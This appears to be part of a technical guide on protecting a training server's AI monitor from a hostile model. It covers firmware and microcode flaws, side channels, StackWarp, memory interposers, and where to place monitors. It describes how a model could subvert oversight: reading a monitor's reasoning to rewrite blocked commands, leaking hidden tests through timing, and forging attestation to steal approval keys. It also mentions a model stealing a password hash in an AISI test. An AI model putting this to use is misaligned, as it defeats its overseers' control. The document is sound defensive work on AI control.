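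The hypervisor could change the addresses at which some of the chip's internal components respond. It could also have the security processor write to memory as part of normal VM management. The researchers made these addresses overlap, so that a write supposedly going to memory changed the chip's internal settings instead. The chip accepted the change because the security processor has the highest privileges on it. The researchers then switched off the ownership checks on devices, which let a graphics card under the hypervisor's control read and write a confidential VM's memory.

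Giersfeld and colleagues got the same results as Fabricked. They turned on debug mode in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average, and forged attestation every time. They confirmed the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

AMD (2026) divides the problem into two flaws. The more serious one has a severity score of 8.5 and affects the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD warns that it could let an attacker run code on the security processor, which goes further than what the researchers demonstrated. The less serious flaw also affects the 7003 series. AMD fixed both flaws in the same firmware releases that fixed Fabricked.

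BREAKFAST is the greater danger to the training server. A model that takes over the hypervisor already has everything the attack requires, and write-protected flash would not stop the attack.

### The microcode-signature flaw

Microcode is updatable code inside the processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. AMD signs its updates, and the processor should reject any others. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that the processor's check of those signatures was faulty. Researchers at Google had found that an attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the secrecy and integrity of a confidential VM.

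The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affects EPYC processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series. Fixes for the older series reached server makers in December 2024. AMD added the newest generation to the affected processors only in April 2025, two months after the first announcement. The bulletin doesn't give a success rate. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* state that Google had patched its machines and had neither found nor received evidence of exploitation.

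Microcode is harder to exclude from the trusted components than platform firmware, because the processor uses it to isolate confidential VMs. A monitor inside such a VM cannot verify the microcode, since all of the monitor's checks depend on it.

### The TDX live-migration flaw

Intel's isolation has also failed against a hostile host. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added nested virtual machines and live migration, which lets cloud providers move a running virtual machine to another server so that they can repair the first one without interrupting the customer. This version has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, which takes it further from Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

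In a 2025 review of the new code with Intel, Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, occurred while the receiving module imported a VM's fixed settings. The host could change the settings after the module checked them but before it used them. According to Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, a host could turn a VM that allowed migration into one that allowed debugging, which exposed its decrypted contents.

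Migration can happen at any time, so a monitor could lose its secrets even after passing attestation. The simplest precaution is to disallow migration of the monitor's VM, since the company doesn't need to move it while it runs.

Intel (2026) rates the flaw 8.4. It affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with older versions of the module. Intel told Swidowski and colleagues that versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform, fix all the vulnerabilities in their report. They found no sign of attacks on Google's customers.

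| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Affected processors | Reported success | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Platform firmware and hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 5; patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | 100% | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5; lesser flaw also on Zen 3 | 100% | Same firmware releases |
| Microcode signatures | Administrator's account on the host | EPYC 7001 to 9005 | Not stated | Microcode and firmware, from December 2024 |
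| TDX live migration | Hypervisor | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Not stated | Updated TDX module, February 2026 |

### How far to trust the design after these failures

The table leaves out at least two related flaws. In October 2025, AMD patched a fault that let an administrator write to the reverse map table while the security processor was setting it up. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists Zen 3 to Zen 5 as affected. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced that an attacker in SMM could break TDX on some Xeon 6 processors because the chip mishandled overlaps between protected memory ranges. An Intel employee found the flaw, and Intel fixed it with new microcode. It is the closest Intel counterpart to Fabricked, although Intel considers the attack complex. Six such flaws in about 18 months are too many for the AI company to treat hostile firmware as a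 solved problem.

AMD appears more often than Intel in this record, but this does not show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it publishes documentation and source code. They gave up on Intel because its checks on the platform firmware are secret. Secrecy also kept Swidowski and colleagues from reviewing the source code of MCHECK, the Intel routine that verifies the firmware's memory layout. Arm's design has had even less testing because the researchers had no hardware to test. Arm plans to require signatures on the whole boot chain. The website for *BreakFAST* (2026) leaves open whether Intel or Arm processors have similar weaknesses.

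All six flaws required control of the host or its firmware. An attacker with that much control can read an ordinary virtual machine without exploiting any flaw, so a confidential VM still makes the attack harder. A confidential VM becomes a liability if the company relies on a valid report enough to remove its other safeguards, such as the separate gateway and the random re-scoring of rewards.

### Protecting and recovering the server

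The company should begin by buying servers that verify the platform firmware in hardware and by confirming that the feature is on. Some motherboards supplement the processor's own check with a separate chip that allows only firmware signed by the motherboard's maker to start. NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience encourage such protection. This protection would stop a model from installing its own UEFI, but not from exploiting a bug in the genuine one. It also fails if the motherboard's maker is the attacker, which matters to customers of cloud providers that build their own boards. Schlüter and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP does not interact with the separate chip. A valid attestation report therefore gives the key server no evidence that the motherboard's check is on.

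Write protection on the flash chip blocks the route that LoJax took. The company should test the setting on each model of server, since LoJax succeeded where manufacturers had misconfigured it. Firmware still needs updates, so there must be a trusted way to write to the chip, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use it. Write protection also leaves the boot partition open to a bootkit like BlackLotus, so Secure Boot and an up-to-date revocation list are needed to protect against that kind of attack.

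The next safeguard is for the key server to require a minimum firmware version. This works even against the forged reports described above, at least on a machine with known flaws. Fabricked changed the launch measurement but not the firmware version, which the key server can read from the certificate for the chip's signing key. A key server that required the patched version would have rejected the vulnerable machine even if its measurement looked correct.

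AMD records the versions of several components separately, and the two attacks on its internal network require different checks. These are AMD's minimum values, converted to ordinary numbers:

| Processor series | For Fabricked | For BREAKFAST |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | SEV-SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 | The same |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | SEV-SNP firmware 28 | Security processor's bootloader 12 |
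| EPYC 9005 | SEV-SNP firmware 5 | Security processor's operating system 2 |

The key server should check both columns and the microcode version. Swidowski and colleagues stress that the customer has to decide whether an environment is trustworthy, even if it pays another company to verify the reports.

A minimum firmware version can't protect against a flaw that nobody has patched. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and the first fix reached server makers on 26 November, 115 days later. During that time, a vulnerable server with the newest firmware would have passed every version check. AMD announced the flaw 139 days after the fix reached server makers. A company that relies on version checks should therefore raise its minimum whenever its server maker releases new firmware, without waiting for a security bulletin. The researchers add that this kind of disclosure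 is awkward in confidential computing, because cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to learn of a flaw before their customers do.

After each patch, the company has to restart the server and attest the monitor again. AMD says the microcode fix appears in attestation only after a firmware update and a reboot. For serious flaws, Intel uses a process called TCB recovery, in which attestation starts to mark older versions as less secure. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says everyone involved has to deploy the updates before customers can compare a machine's report with the signed reference values. A monitor that passed its check before the patch keeps running on the vulnerable firmware until someone stops it.

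The new report shows that the firmware is now current, but not whether an attacker used the flaw last week. If the company suspects one did, it should give the monitor a new signing key, replace the hidden tests and re-score the rewards from that period.

If the company suspects the firmware, it should first remove the server's chip from the key server's list, so that the server receives no more secrets, and set the gateway to reject approvals signed with the server's old key. It can then copy the contents of the flash chip for investigators and rewrite the flash chip with the manufacturer's image. Technicians should do this with external equipment, because a bootkit could intercept an ordinary update and falsely report that it had succeeded. Reading the flash chip back with the same equipment confirms that the new image is in place.

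Correctly rewriting the motherboard's firmware cleans only one chip. The server's management controller, network cards, disks and GPUs have their own firmware, where an attacker could hide and then reinfect the motherboard. Replacing a server that guards a monitor is often cheaper than checking every part. The new server's firmware may be as old as the previous server's, so the company should update it before adding the new server's chip to the key server's list.

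## Side channels and physical attacks on memory

Even if the company has installed every firmware patch and the isolation works as specified, some information leaks through side channels. A model that controls the host can't read the monitor's memory, but it can observe how the monitor uses the processor. A person who opens the server can do more by attaching equipment to its memory.

### What a hostile host can observe

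The simplest leak is timing. The host can observe when the monitor receives a command and when it responds, so the host can distinguish a long analysis from a short one.

The host can learn more by tracking which memory pages the monitor accesses. It manages the server's memory, so it can temporarily block one of the monitor's pages. When the monitor next needs that page, the processor reports a fault that reveals the page's address to the host, but not its contents. By repeating this with many pages, the host learns which parts of its own program and data the monitor uses, and in what order.

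Performance counters count events inside the processor, such as completed instructions, and help programmers find slow code. Researchers at TU Graz identified 228 counters that are visible on SEV-SNP systems and might reveal information about a VM's data. Cloud providers could switch the counters off, but they use them to monitor computing power, and some security tools use them to detect malware.

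Encrypted memory also leaks information to anyone who can read it repeatedly, because the encryption is deterministic and a repeated value looks the same each time. TDX and Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, prevent the hypervisor from reading the encrypted bytes, so on those chips this leak matters mainly when someone attaches equipment to the memory.

*SNPeek* (2025) describes a toolkit that records page and cache activity from ordinary SEV-SNP guests, and optionally performance counters and encrypted memory. Its analysis accounts for an attacker who chooses some of the guest's inputs, because well-crafted inputs can leak more than natural ones. The watched model is in this position because it writes the commands that the monitor reads.

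### What the leaks are worth against a monitor

Side channels add little to what the model can already learn about the monitor's threshold by varying its commands and noting which ones the monitor blocks.

The monitor's confidential instructions and written reasoning are more exposed. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model running on the main processor in a TDX confidential VM. Some software saves time by skipping the weights of neurons, the model's small computing units, that are inactive for a given piece of text, so the weights it skips depend on the text. By watching page accesses for just 100 neurons, the researchers reconstructed both the prompts and the replies almost completely. The reconstructions had a BLEU score, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.95 for every model and dataset. The attack slowed the language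 model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so its owner might not notice.

On the training server, the model could use such an attack to read why the monitor blocked a command, then rewrite the command to avoid that objection. The attack needs a copy of the monitor's base model, which is easy to get if the company started from a public one. The attack still worked when the company had privately fine-tuned the monitor by training a small add-on to the base model, though it then required watching 400 neurons. The company can close this particular leak by using software that reads all the weights every time, but the monitor then loses the speed it would gain by skipping some.

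Jo and colleagues assumed that the operator had already fixed a simpler leak, which comes from the software looking up each token in a table. The attack in *I Know What You Said* (2025) observes those lookups through the processor's cache. It works even when a GPU runs the language model, as long as the main processor still does the lookups. The attack targeted local language models outside a TEE, and noise in the cache caused missing and wrong tokens. Other parts of a language model may also leak, but according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention patterns or stored intermediate results in TEEs.

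The grader can leak its hidden tests through the time it takes to compare two numbers. Suppose the expected answer has eight digits, so there are 100 million possibilities. If the grader compares one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake, a host that can measure the comparison time learns how many leading digits were right. The model then needs at most ten guesses for each digit, or 80 in total. The grader can prevent this by always comparing all eight digits. Programmers call code constant-time when its duration and memory accesses don't depend on the secret.

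A leak of the signing key would do more damage than a leak of the monitor's instructions or the tests. A model that knows the instructions still has to get each command past the monitor, and the company can replace leaked tests. With the key, the model could approve its own uploads, and the gateway could not distinguish its approvals from real ones. Good cryptographic libraries sign in constant time, which protects the key against attacks that observe timing or page accesses, but not against someone who can watch encrypted memory repeatedly.

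### StackWarp

Unlike side channels, which only reveal information, StackWarp breaks the monitor's integrity. The host can use it to change what the monitor does, even without reading the monitor's memory.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two programs at once. A hypervisor on one half of an AMD core could change an undocumented setting that affected a confidential VM on the other half. This moved the VM's stack pointer, which tells a program where it keeps temporary values and where to continue after finishing a subtask. The program could then use a wrong value or continue in the wrong place. Memory encryption and ownership checks did not prevent this because the hypervisor never touched the VM's memory.

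| Result inside an SEV-SNP guest | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Logging in without the password | 7 of 10 |
| Giving an ordinary user full administrative rights | 16 of 20 |
| Running the attacker's instructions in the guest's kernel | 10 of 10 |
| Producing a faulty signature that reveals the private key | 49 of 100 |

The login result is the most worrying for the monitor. A password check and a monitor both produce a yes or a no, so the same kind of attack might make the monitor sign an approval for a command it should have blocked. The signature would be genuine, and the VM would still pass attestation. Constant-time code doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on leaked information. Checking every signature before release would keep a faulty one from revealing the key but would not correct a wrong verdict.

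AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. AMD released new microcode in July 2025 and announced the flaw in January 2026. It rates the severity at 3.2 out of 10 and counts only a small loss of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery of a private key. The company's key server can check the microcode version in the attestation report, except on the 8004 series, for which AMD gives no value to check.

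Turning off SMT also stops the attack, but a model that controls the host might turn it back on. AMD has announced a feature that keeps the other half of the core idle while a confidential VM runs, and attestation shows whether this feature is on. Zhang and colleagues could not test it because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

The StackWarp paper reports no similar effect on the one Intel TDX processor tested. CacheWarp, StackWarp's predecessor on AMD, let the hypervisor make a guest continue with old memory contents, so a lack of freshness has at least once been exploitable by software as well as by physical attacks. AMD fixed that flaw on Zen 3, with microcode, and on Zen 4.

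### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

An interposer is a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. In 2025, researchers built two, WireTap and Battering RAM, for DDR4, the older generation of server memory. The WireTap setup cost about $1,000 and Battering RAM under $50, according to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025). WireTap extracted a key that could sign false SGX attestation reports. Battering RAM could read and change SGX memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

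*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The device only observes the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could recognise repeated values while the processor signed an attestation report. They used these to work out the signing key without decrypting the memory directly.

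The key came from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. The researchers could use it to sign a valid TDX or SGX report for any software, even software running outside a TEE. They also presented an attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's confidential computing check while running GPU jobs with no hardware protection. An attacker could do the same with a false monitor. The key server would receive evidence of a protected processor and GPU, and would send the monitor's weights and signing key to an ordinary computer.

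Ciphertext Hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors did not stop the researchers from extracting signing keys from a confidential VM that used the constant-time code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The feature hides encrypted memory only from the hypervisor, not from someone monitoring the wires between the processor and memory. An attacker could steal a monitor's approval key from memory this way even if the monitor's code has no bugs.

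Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update. Intel's early SGX encryption did not produce repeated ciphertexts, but it protected far less memory. Mixing random values into a program's secrets, as Intel suggests, would still leave the processor's own attestation software exposed.

An attacker can also steal attestation keys without opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC 7003 processor derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, so the key server's minimum version requirement no longer protects against forged reports from that chip. A monitored model might carry out this attack without human help, which makes it a greater concern than an interposer. The attack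 starts with old firmware, so write protection on the flash chip could block it, but the company would still do better to keep its monitor off these processors.

### DDRop and the writes that vanish

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop, an attack that changes memory traffic rather than only observing it, as TEE.fail does. Their interposer drops chosen memory writes, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were current. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for ten devices, excluding assembly and research. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the interposer is the first to alter DDR5 traffic, and it runs at full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

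The attack exploits the lack of freshness in large-memory TEEs, so encryption does not prevent it.

On Intel TDX, the attack reaches far beyond a single old value. When the TDX module creates a new page table, it writes empty entries first. If the device drops those writes, entries that the attacker prepared earlier remain. The attacker's own confidential VM can then reach any address in the server's memory. What it can do there depends on which integrity mode the company has chosen:

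- **Logical integrity, the default.** The attacker can switch another VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt, and copy its decrypted memory. The attacker then restores the original settings, so the victim continues with a normal attestation status. The monitor would lose its signing key without any visible sign.
- **Cryptographic integrity.** This mode protects the settings of other VMs, because they use different keys. The attacker can still overwrite the launch measurement of a VM that they started themselves. A false monitor could therefore present the real monitor's measurement and receive its secrets.

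DDRop also affects SEV-SNP, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that they could interfere with protected VMs on AMD, but claim forged attestation only for TDX. An outdated verdict in memory could still harm a monitor on AMD.

The four devices attack different guarantees, and only the last two work on current memory.

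| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity on SGX; attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; attestation on SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Integrity, for lack of freshness; attestation on TDX |

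A lasting fix needs new hardware. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes that the processor and the memory module agree on a secret key each time the machine starts and use it, with a shared counter, to authenticate their traffic. If a write is dropped, the two sides' counter values should no longer match. This design would need memory modules with their own keys and certificates, which today's servers do not have.

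### Whether physical attacks should count

The chip makers' security guarantees for their TEEs exclude all these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD also said DDRop was out of scope because it is a physical attack.

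Schneier (2025) disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that protection from physical attack would need tamper-resistant hardware, such as that in dedicated security modules. Stubbs is fair about what a TEE can do, but vendors advertise confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines.

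De Meulemeester and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could get physical access to a server, in response to the objection that nobody could. A technician or contractor might have access to the rack. Someone might fit an interposer or swap a memory module before delivery. A government might compel the owner to give it access.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, partly supports the vendors' position. Large cloud providers have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so an interposer attack there would probably involve several people and leave traces. The essay also points out that the guarantee then depends entirely on those measures, because an insider needs only brief access.

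A monitored model would need a person to install an interposer, and it has no legal power to compel anyone to help. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is therefore more reasonable for a hostile model than for a hostile operator, provided the building is well guarded and owned by a company that wants the monitor to work. But DDRop requires only one brief visit to the machine. The rest of the attack runs in software, and a model that controls the host could carry out that part itself. A technician could also help unknowingly by installing a replacement memory module that a supplier has tampered with.

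The company can make such help harder to get by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens the server, buying memory from a supplier it trusts, and comparing each module with a photograph of the original. If the server goes offline without explanation, the key server should withhold the monitor's secrets until someone has looked inside the offline machine. These precautions cost little compared with a training run, but they protect only servers in the company's own building.

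### Why one opened machine can matter everywhere

An accomplice could buy a server with the same kind of processor, attach an interposer at home and extract the processor's attestation key, all without entering that building. They could use the stolen key to sign a false report containing the monitor's measurement, and the model could divert the key server's connection to them. If the key server accepted every genuine Intel processor, it would then send the accomplice the monitor's signing key. The model could use that key to approve its own uploads on a server that nobody has opened.

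The key server's list of approved chips stops this even though the attacker can forge reports, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to a specific chip. The list also protects against a borrowed GPU report, because the false monitor first has to pass the processor's check. In *TEE Anchor*, the list consists of certificates that the owner signs for each chip. Checking one added about five milliseconds to attestation on TDX. The owner can revoke a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker.

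There are other ways to vouch for a machine's owner. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a statement about an Intel processor. AMD can issue special attestation keys to cloud providers, so that a report shows which provider runs the machine. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, has people inspect servers and record which chips they contain. A company that owns its servers can instead keep a list of chip numbers, but a customer renting servers needs someone else's statement.

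After WireTap and TEE.fail, blockchain networks that relied on attestation faced the same problem, because some let anyone with a valid report join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond a valid report on who could join or added them.

The list fails if someone opens a machine on it. *TEE Anchor*'s threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, whether through poor management or a compromised supplier. An attacker who opens one server in the company's building could use it to vouch for false monitors anywhere, because the key server accepts its chip number. The company can limit this risk by listing only the few servers that run monitors and graders, and by giving each one its own signing key for approvals, which the gateway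 can cancel separately.

If the company finds an interposer, removing it is not enough, because the attacker may already have copied the keys. The company should also take the chip off the list and replace the server's secrets, as it would after a firmware attack. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the platform a new identity. Reports forged under the old identity will not match the new identity's endorsement, so the company can list the server again after inspecting the hardware.

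## Choosing between the same machine, a separate card and a separate machine

StackWarp and the attacks that track memory pages only work if the monitor shares a processor with the attacker. The company could avoid them by moving the monitor to a card with its own processor and memory inside the training server, or to a different machine. Either move also takes the monitor further from the activity it has to check.

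### Early monitors on cards

Researchers put security monitors on separate cards long before they began monitoring AI agents. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a coprocessor that checks a computer's kernel for unauthorised changes. It sits on an expansion card and reads the computer's memory directly, so it should keep working even after an attacker has taken over the kernel. Petroni and colleagues report that it detected 12 real rootkits (programs that alter the kernel to hide an intruder), each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the computer by less than 1%.

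A card like this can miss anything that happens between two checks. If the model altered the kernel, uploaded the source code and restored the kernel within 20 seconds, the next check might find nothing. The card also can't read the processor's registers, one of which determines which page tables are in use, so an attacker could leave a clean kernel where the card looks for it and run an altered one elsewhere. A card that only reads memory also can't block an action until someone approves it.

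Raw memory is also hard to interpret, a problem researchers call the semantic gap. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) narrowed this gap by adding instructions to the monitored code that report its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor. Because the reports come from the monitored code itself, the coprocessor cannot rely on them once an attacker can rewrite that code.

Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) kept the monitor on the host and moved only its keys to separate hardware. In *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, they combined a runtime monitor, which checks a program as it runs, with a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys without releasing them. They accept that an attacker with full control of the host also controls the monitor. Their log scheme only prevents the attacker from secretly changing entries written before the takeover.

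An HSM would stop the model from copying the company's approval key, but a model that controls the host could still use it to sign approvals, because the HSM cannot verify who is behind a request. Abela and colleagues also warn that sending logs to another machine may just move the problem there. This is true if the same password opens both machines. Otherwise the model has to break into the second machine too, and controlling the host does little to help it do that.

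### Nvidia's Sentry

A DPU can do more than Copilot because it is also a network card that the server's traffic passes through. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes monitoring software for Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU. The agent and its tools run on an Nvidia Vera processor, inside the OpenShell runtime. The language model runs elsewhere, and the only path to it goes through the DPU.

Sentry has two main parts. DOCA Tower is a proxy that inspects the agent's traffic in both directions. According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page, Tower also decrypts this traffic and compares each request with written rules. DOCA Argus reads the server's memory to check the container or small virtual machine the agent runs in.

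If the model took over the host in this design, it could switch off OpenShell but should not be able to switch off Sentry. The DPU could then cut the agent off from its language model, which would stop the agent from planning further steps. The training company would first have to rearrange its equipment, because its model and sandboxes share one server, so the commands between them never cross a network card.

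Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports Nvidia's claims that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds and that it increases agent capacity by up to 20%. These claims about a new product are not independent test results. Stopping an agent quickly also doesn't show that Sentry can notice when an agent has done something wrong. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour.

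Even a few milliseconds can be too long. WWT, a technology reseller, says each network port in this design runs at 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, a port can send 100 megabytes in one millisecond, which could be enough for the company's source code. Sentry should therefore hold uploads until it has checked them, and the company should treat the fast stop as a backup.

Nvidia's documentation gives a better idea of what reading memory from a DPU involves. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, in an archived version, describes a service that reports new processes, suspicious remote connections, and the hashes of running programs and libraries. It shares several of Copilot's limits:

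- It scans memory at intervals, although the company can set the interval in milliseconds.
- It needs a map of the kernel's data structures. The guide has administrators generate this map on the watched machine and repeat the step after every kernel update. The company should generate it on a clean machine with the same kernel, or a compromised host could supply a false map.
- On some servers, the card can read memory only after an administrator changes a setting on the host. A model that controls the host could change it back.

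Hashes also reveal little about what a coding agent does. If the model writes a harmful script and runs it in Python, the hash of the Python interpreter stays the same.

Argus cannot inspect an agent that runs in a confidential VM, because the processor's ownership checks also keep the card out. The company has to choose between hiding the agent's memory from the host and letting the card read it. Tower's checks on network traffic work in either case.

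Some traffic does not pass through the DPU. WWT says that data moving between GPUs in a rack over NVLink does not cross it. InfiniBand, another type of network used for large training runs, has its own cards, and its traffic does not pass through the DPU directly. A DPU could therefore catch an upload over the ordinary network but not a false reward that the training software uses inside the server.

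### Guillotine

Mediation can also start inside the processor. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a server in which some processor cores run only the AI model and others run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory and caches, which removes the shared caches that many side channels depend on. The model's cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can still pause the model's cores, read their registers and memory, or turn them off.

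The model can reach a device only through a port, a channel that the hypervisor grants for that device. Suppose the model wants to send a network message:

1. It writes the request to a small area of memory that both sides can use.
2. It interrupts one of the hypervisor's cores.
3. The hypervisor logs and checks the request.
4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor operates the network card itself and returns the result through the shared area.

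The same procedure applies to disks and even GPUs. It would give a monitor complete mediation, including access to commands, which Sentry lacks when the model and its sandbox share a server. Mickens and colleagues treat the monitor as a black box but include it in the trusted computing base (TCB).

Guillotine has six isolation levels, which range from normal operation to physically destroying the hardware. In between, administrators can close all the ports, disconnect the cables or damage them so that they need replacing. Seven administrators share control. Five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three can tighten them. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to free itself. It would also need five to block a shutdown, because any three of the others could order one. However, three corrupt or mistaken administrators could have the hardware destroyed.

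The paper reports no prototype or measurements. Guillotine would need new processors, and its designers also want a hypervisor mathematically proven correct. Sending every GPU request through another core might slow the model considerably. The design covers models in use after training, so it does not address the company's rewards and weight updates.

The company could still copy some of Guillotine's safeguards with ordinary equipment. In Guillotine, the hypervisor and the administrators' console regularly exchange messages, and the system disconnects itself if the messages stop. A separate machine that controls the training server's network switch and power supply could do much the same.

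### A monitor on another machine

A monitor on a separate machine shares no processor, cache or memory with the model. StackWarp, page tracking, BREAKFAST and a bootkit on the training server cannot reach it. The model can still attack the monitor over the network, exploit a bug in how it reads commands, or measure how long it takes to reply.

A monitor on a separate machine can still miss input, because a host that forwards the commands can leave out the upload. The monitor has to be on a path that the action must take. It can hold every connection if it is on the network path, provided it can decrypt the traffic and refuses connections it cannot read. If it is on the storage path, it serves the training server's files and can check each request, as Airlock's supervisor does from a neighbouring VM. In either position, it cannot observe work that stays in the training server's memory.

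If a round trip to the other machine takes 0.5 milliseconds, a task with 50 commands takes 25 milliseconds longer, which is negligible next to a language model that needs more than a second for each verdict. But a program that opens 10,000 small files one after another would take 5 seconds longer, so the company should keep temporary files on the training server and put only the important files on the separate machine.

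The next table compares the three locations. It assumes that the separate machine is on the network path and has its own administrators' passwords.

| | Confidential VM on the training server | DPU in the training server | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB | Processor, its security firmware and the VM's software | The DPU's chip, firmware, operating system and monitoring software | All its hardware and software, plus the switches that route traffic through it |
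| What it can observe | What the host delivers, unless the VM carries the traffic itself | Traffic through the card and some of the host's memory | Network traffic and files it serves |
| Shared hardware | Processor, caches, memory and power | Power and the connection to the host | Network only |
| Delay | Microseconds to signal a neighbouring VM | Short, because the traffic already crosses the card | Under a millisecond in the same building |
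| Cost | Some speed, especially on GPUs | A supported card in every server | An extra machine, which can serve many servers |
| Sandbox code and kernel | Stopped, barring bugs in the monitor | Stopped, barring bugs in the monitor | Stopped, barring bugs in the monitor |
| Host administrator | Cannot alter the monitor but can withhold input | Stopped on the network if the host cannot reconfigure the card | Stopped on the network |
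| Platform firmware | As above, if the processor has no flaw like Fabricked | As above, but may block memory reads | Stopped on the network |
| Physical access to the training server | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if nobody can reroute the cables |
| Vendor of the monitor's chip | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

### A laboratory's own data centre

The training company owns its building and wants the monitor to work, so the main threat is the model. The company should put the monitor on a separate machine in the network path, along with the gateway that checks approvals. The monitor already needs its own GPU, so the move costs little more than the price of a server to hold that GPU. If the company trusts that machine's administrators, it can also turn off the GPU's confidential mode to avoid the slowdown.

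The grader and the reward model can move too, with the submitted programs running on a machine that holds no secrets. The training software has to stay with the GPUs it uses, so the company still needs to check weight updates.

Separate passwords matter as much as separate hardware. If one administrator's account covers both the training server and the monitor, a model that steals the password hash, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, doesn't have to break any isolation to reach the monitor. Running different software on the two machines also helps, because the same unknown flaw is then less likely to compromise both.

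A DPU is a reasonable addition if the company is buying servers that support one. It can disconnect a single server quickly, while the separate machine runs the larger monitor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported hardware, so the company may not be able to add it to older servers.

### Rented cloud servers

A company that rents its servers can't choose the cables and usually can't install its own software on the DPU, because the cloud provider controls both. But the provider's control can also protect the network's setup from a model that takes over the rented server. Nvidia describes how BlueField-4 can configure a server's other network cards without involving the main processor, so that even a customer who controls the whole server can't tamper with that setup.

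The company should rent a second server for the monitor and set the cloud's network rules so that the training server can reach the outside only through the monitor's server. The monitor should run in a confidential VM, because the provider's administrators control the physical machine it runs on. Renting a whole physical server keeps other customers, including any accomplice of the model, off the same processor.

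These rules are only as safe as the cloud account that sets them. If the model finds that account's password on the training server, it can change the route with an ordinary request to the provider. The company should keep the password and the key server in its own building.

### An outside auditor and a distrusted operator

An auditor may have to check whether a company that would prefer to cheat is monitoring its model. The company owns the building and can attach an interposer to a server's memory, so a confidential VM is weak evidence on its own. A DPU that the company supplies is no better, because the company can configure it before the auditor arrives.

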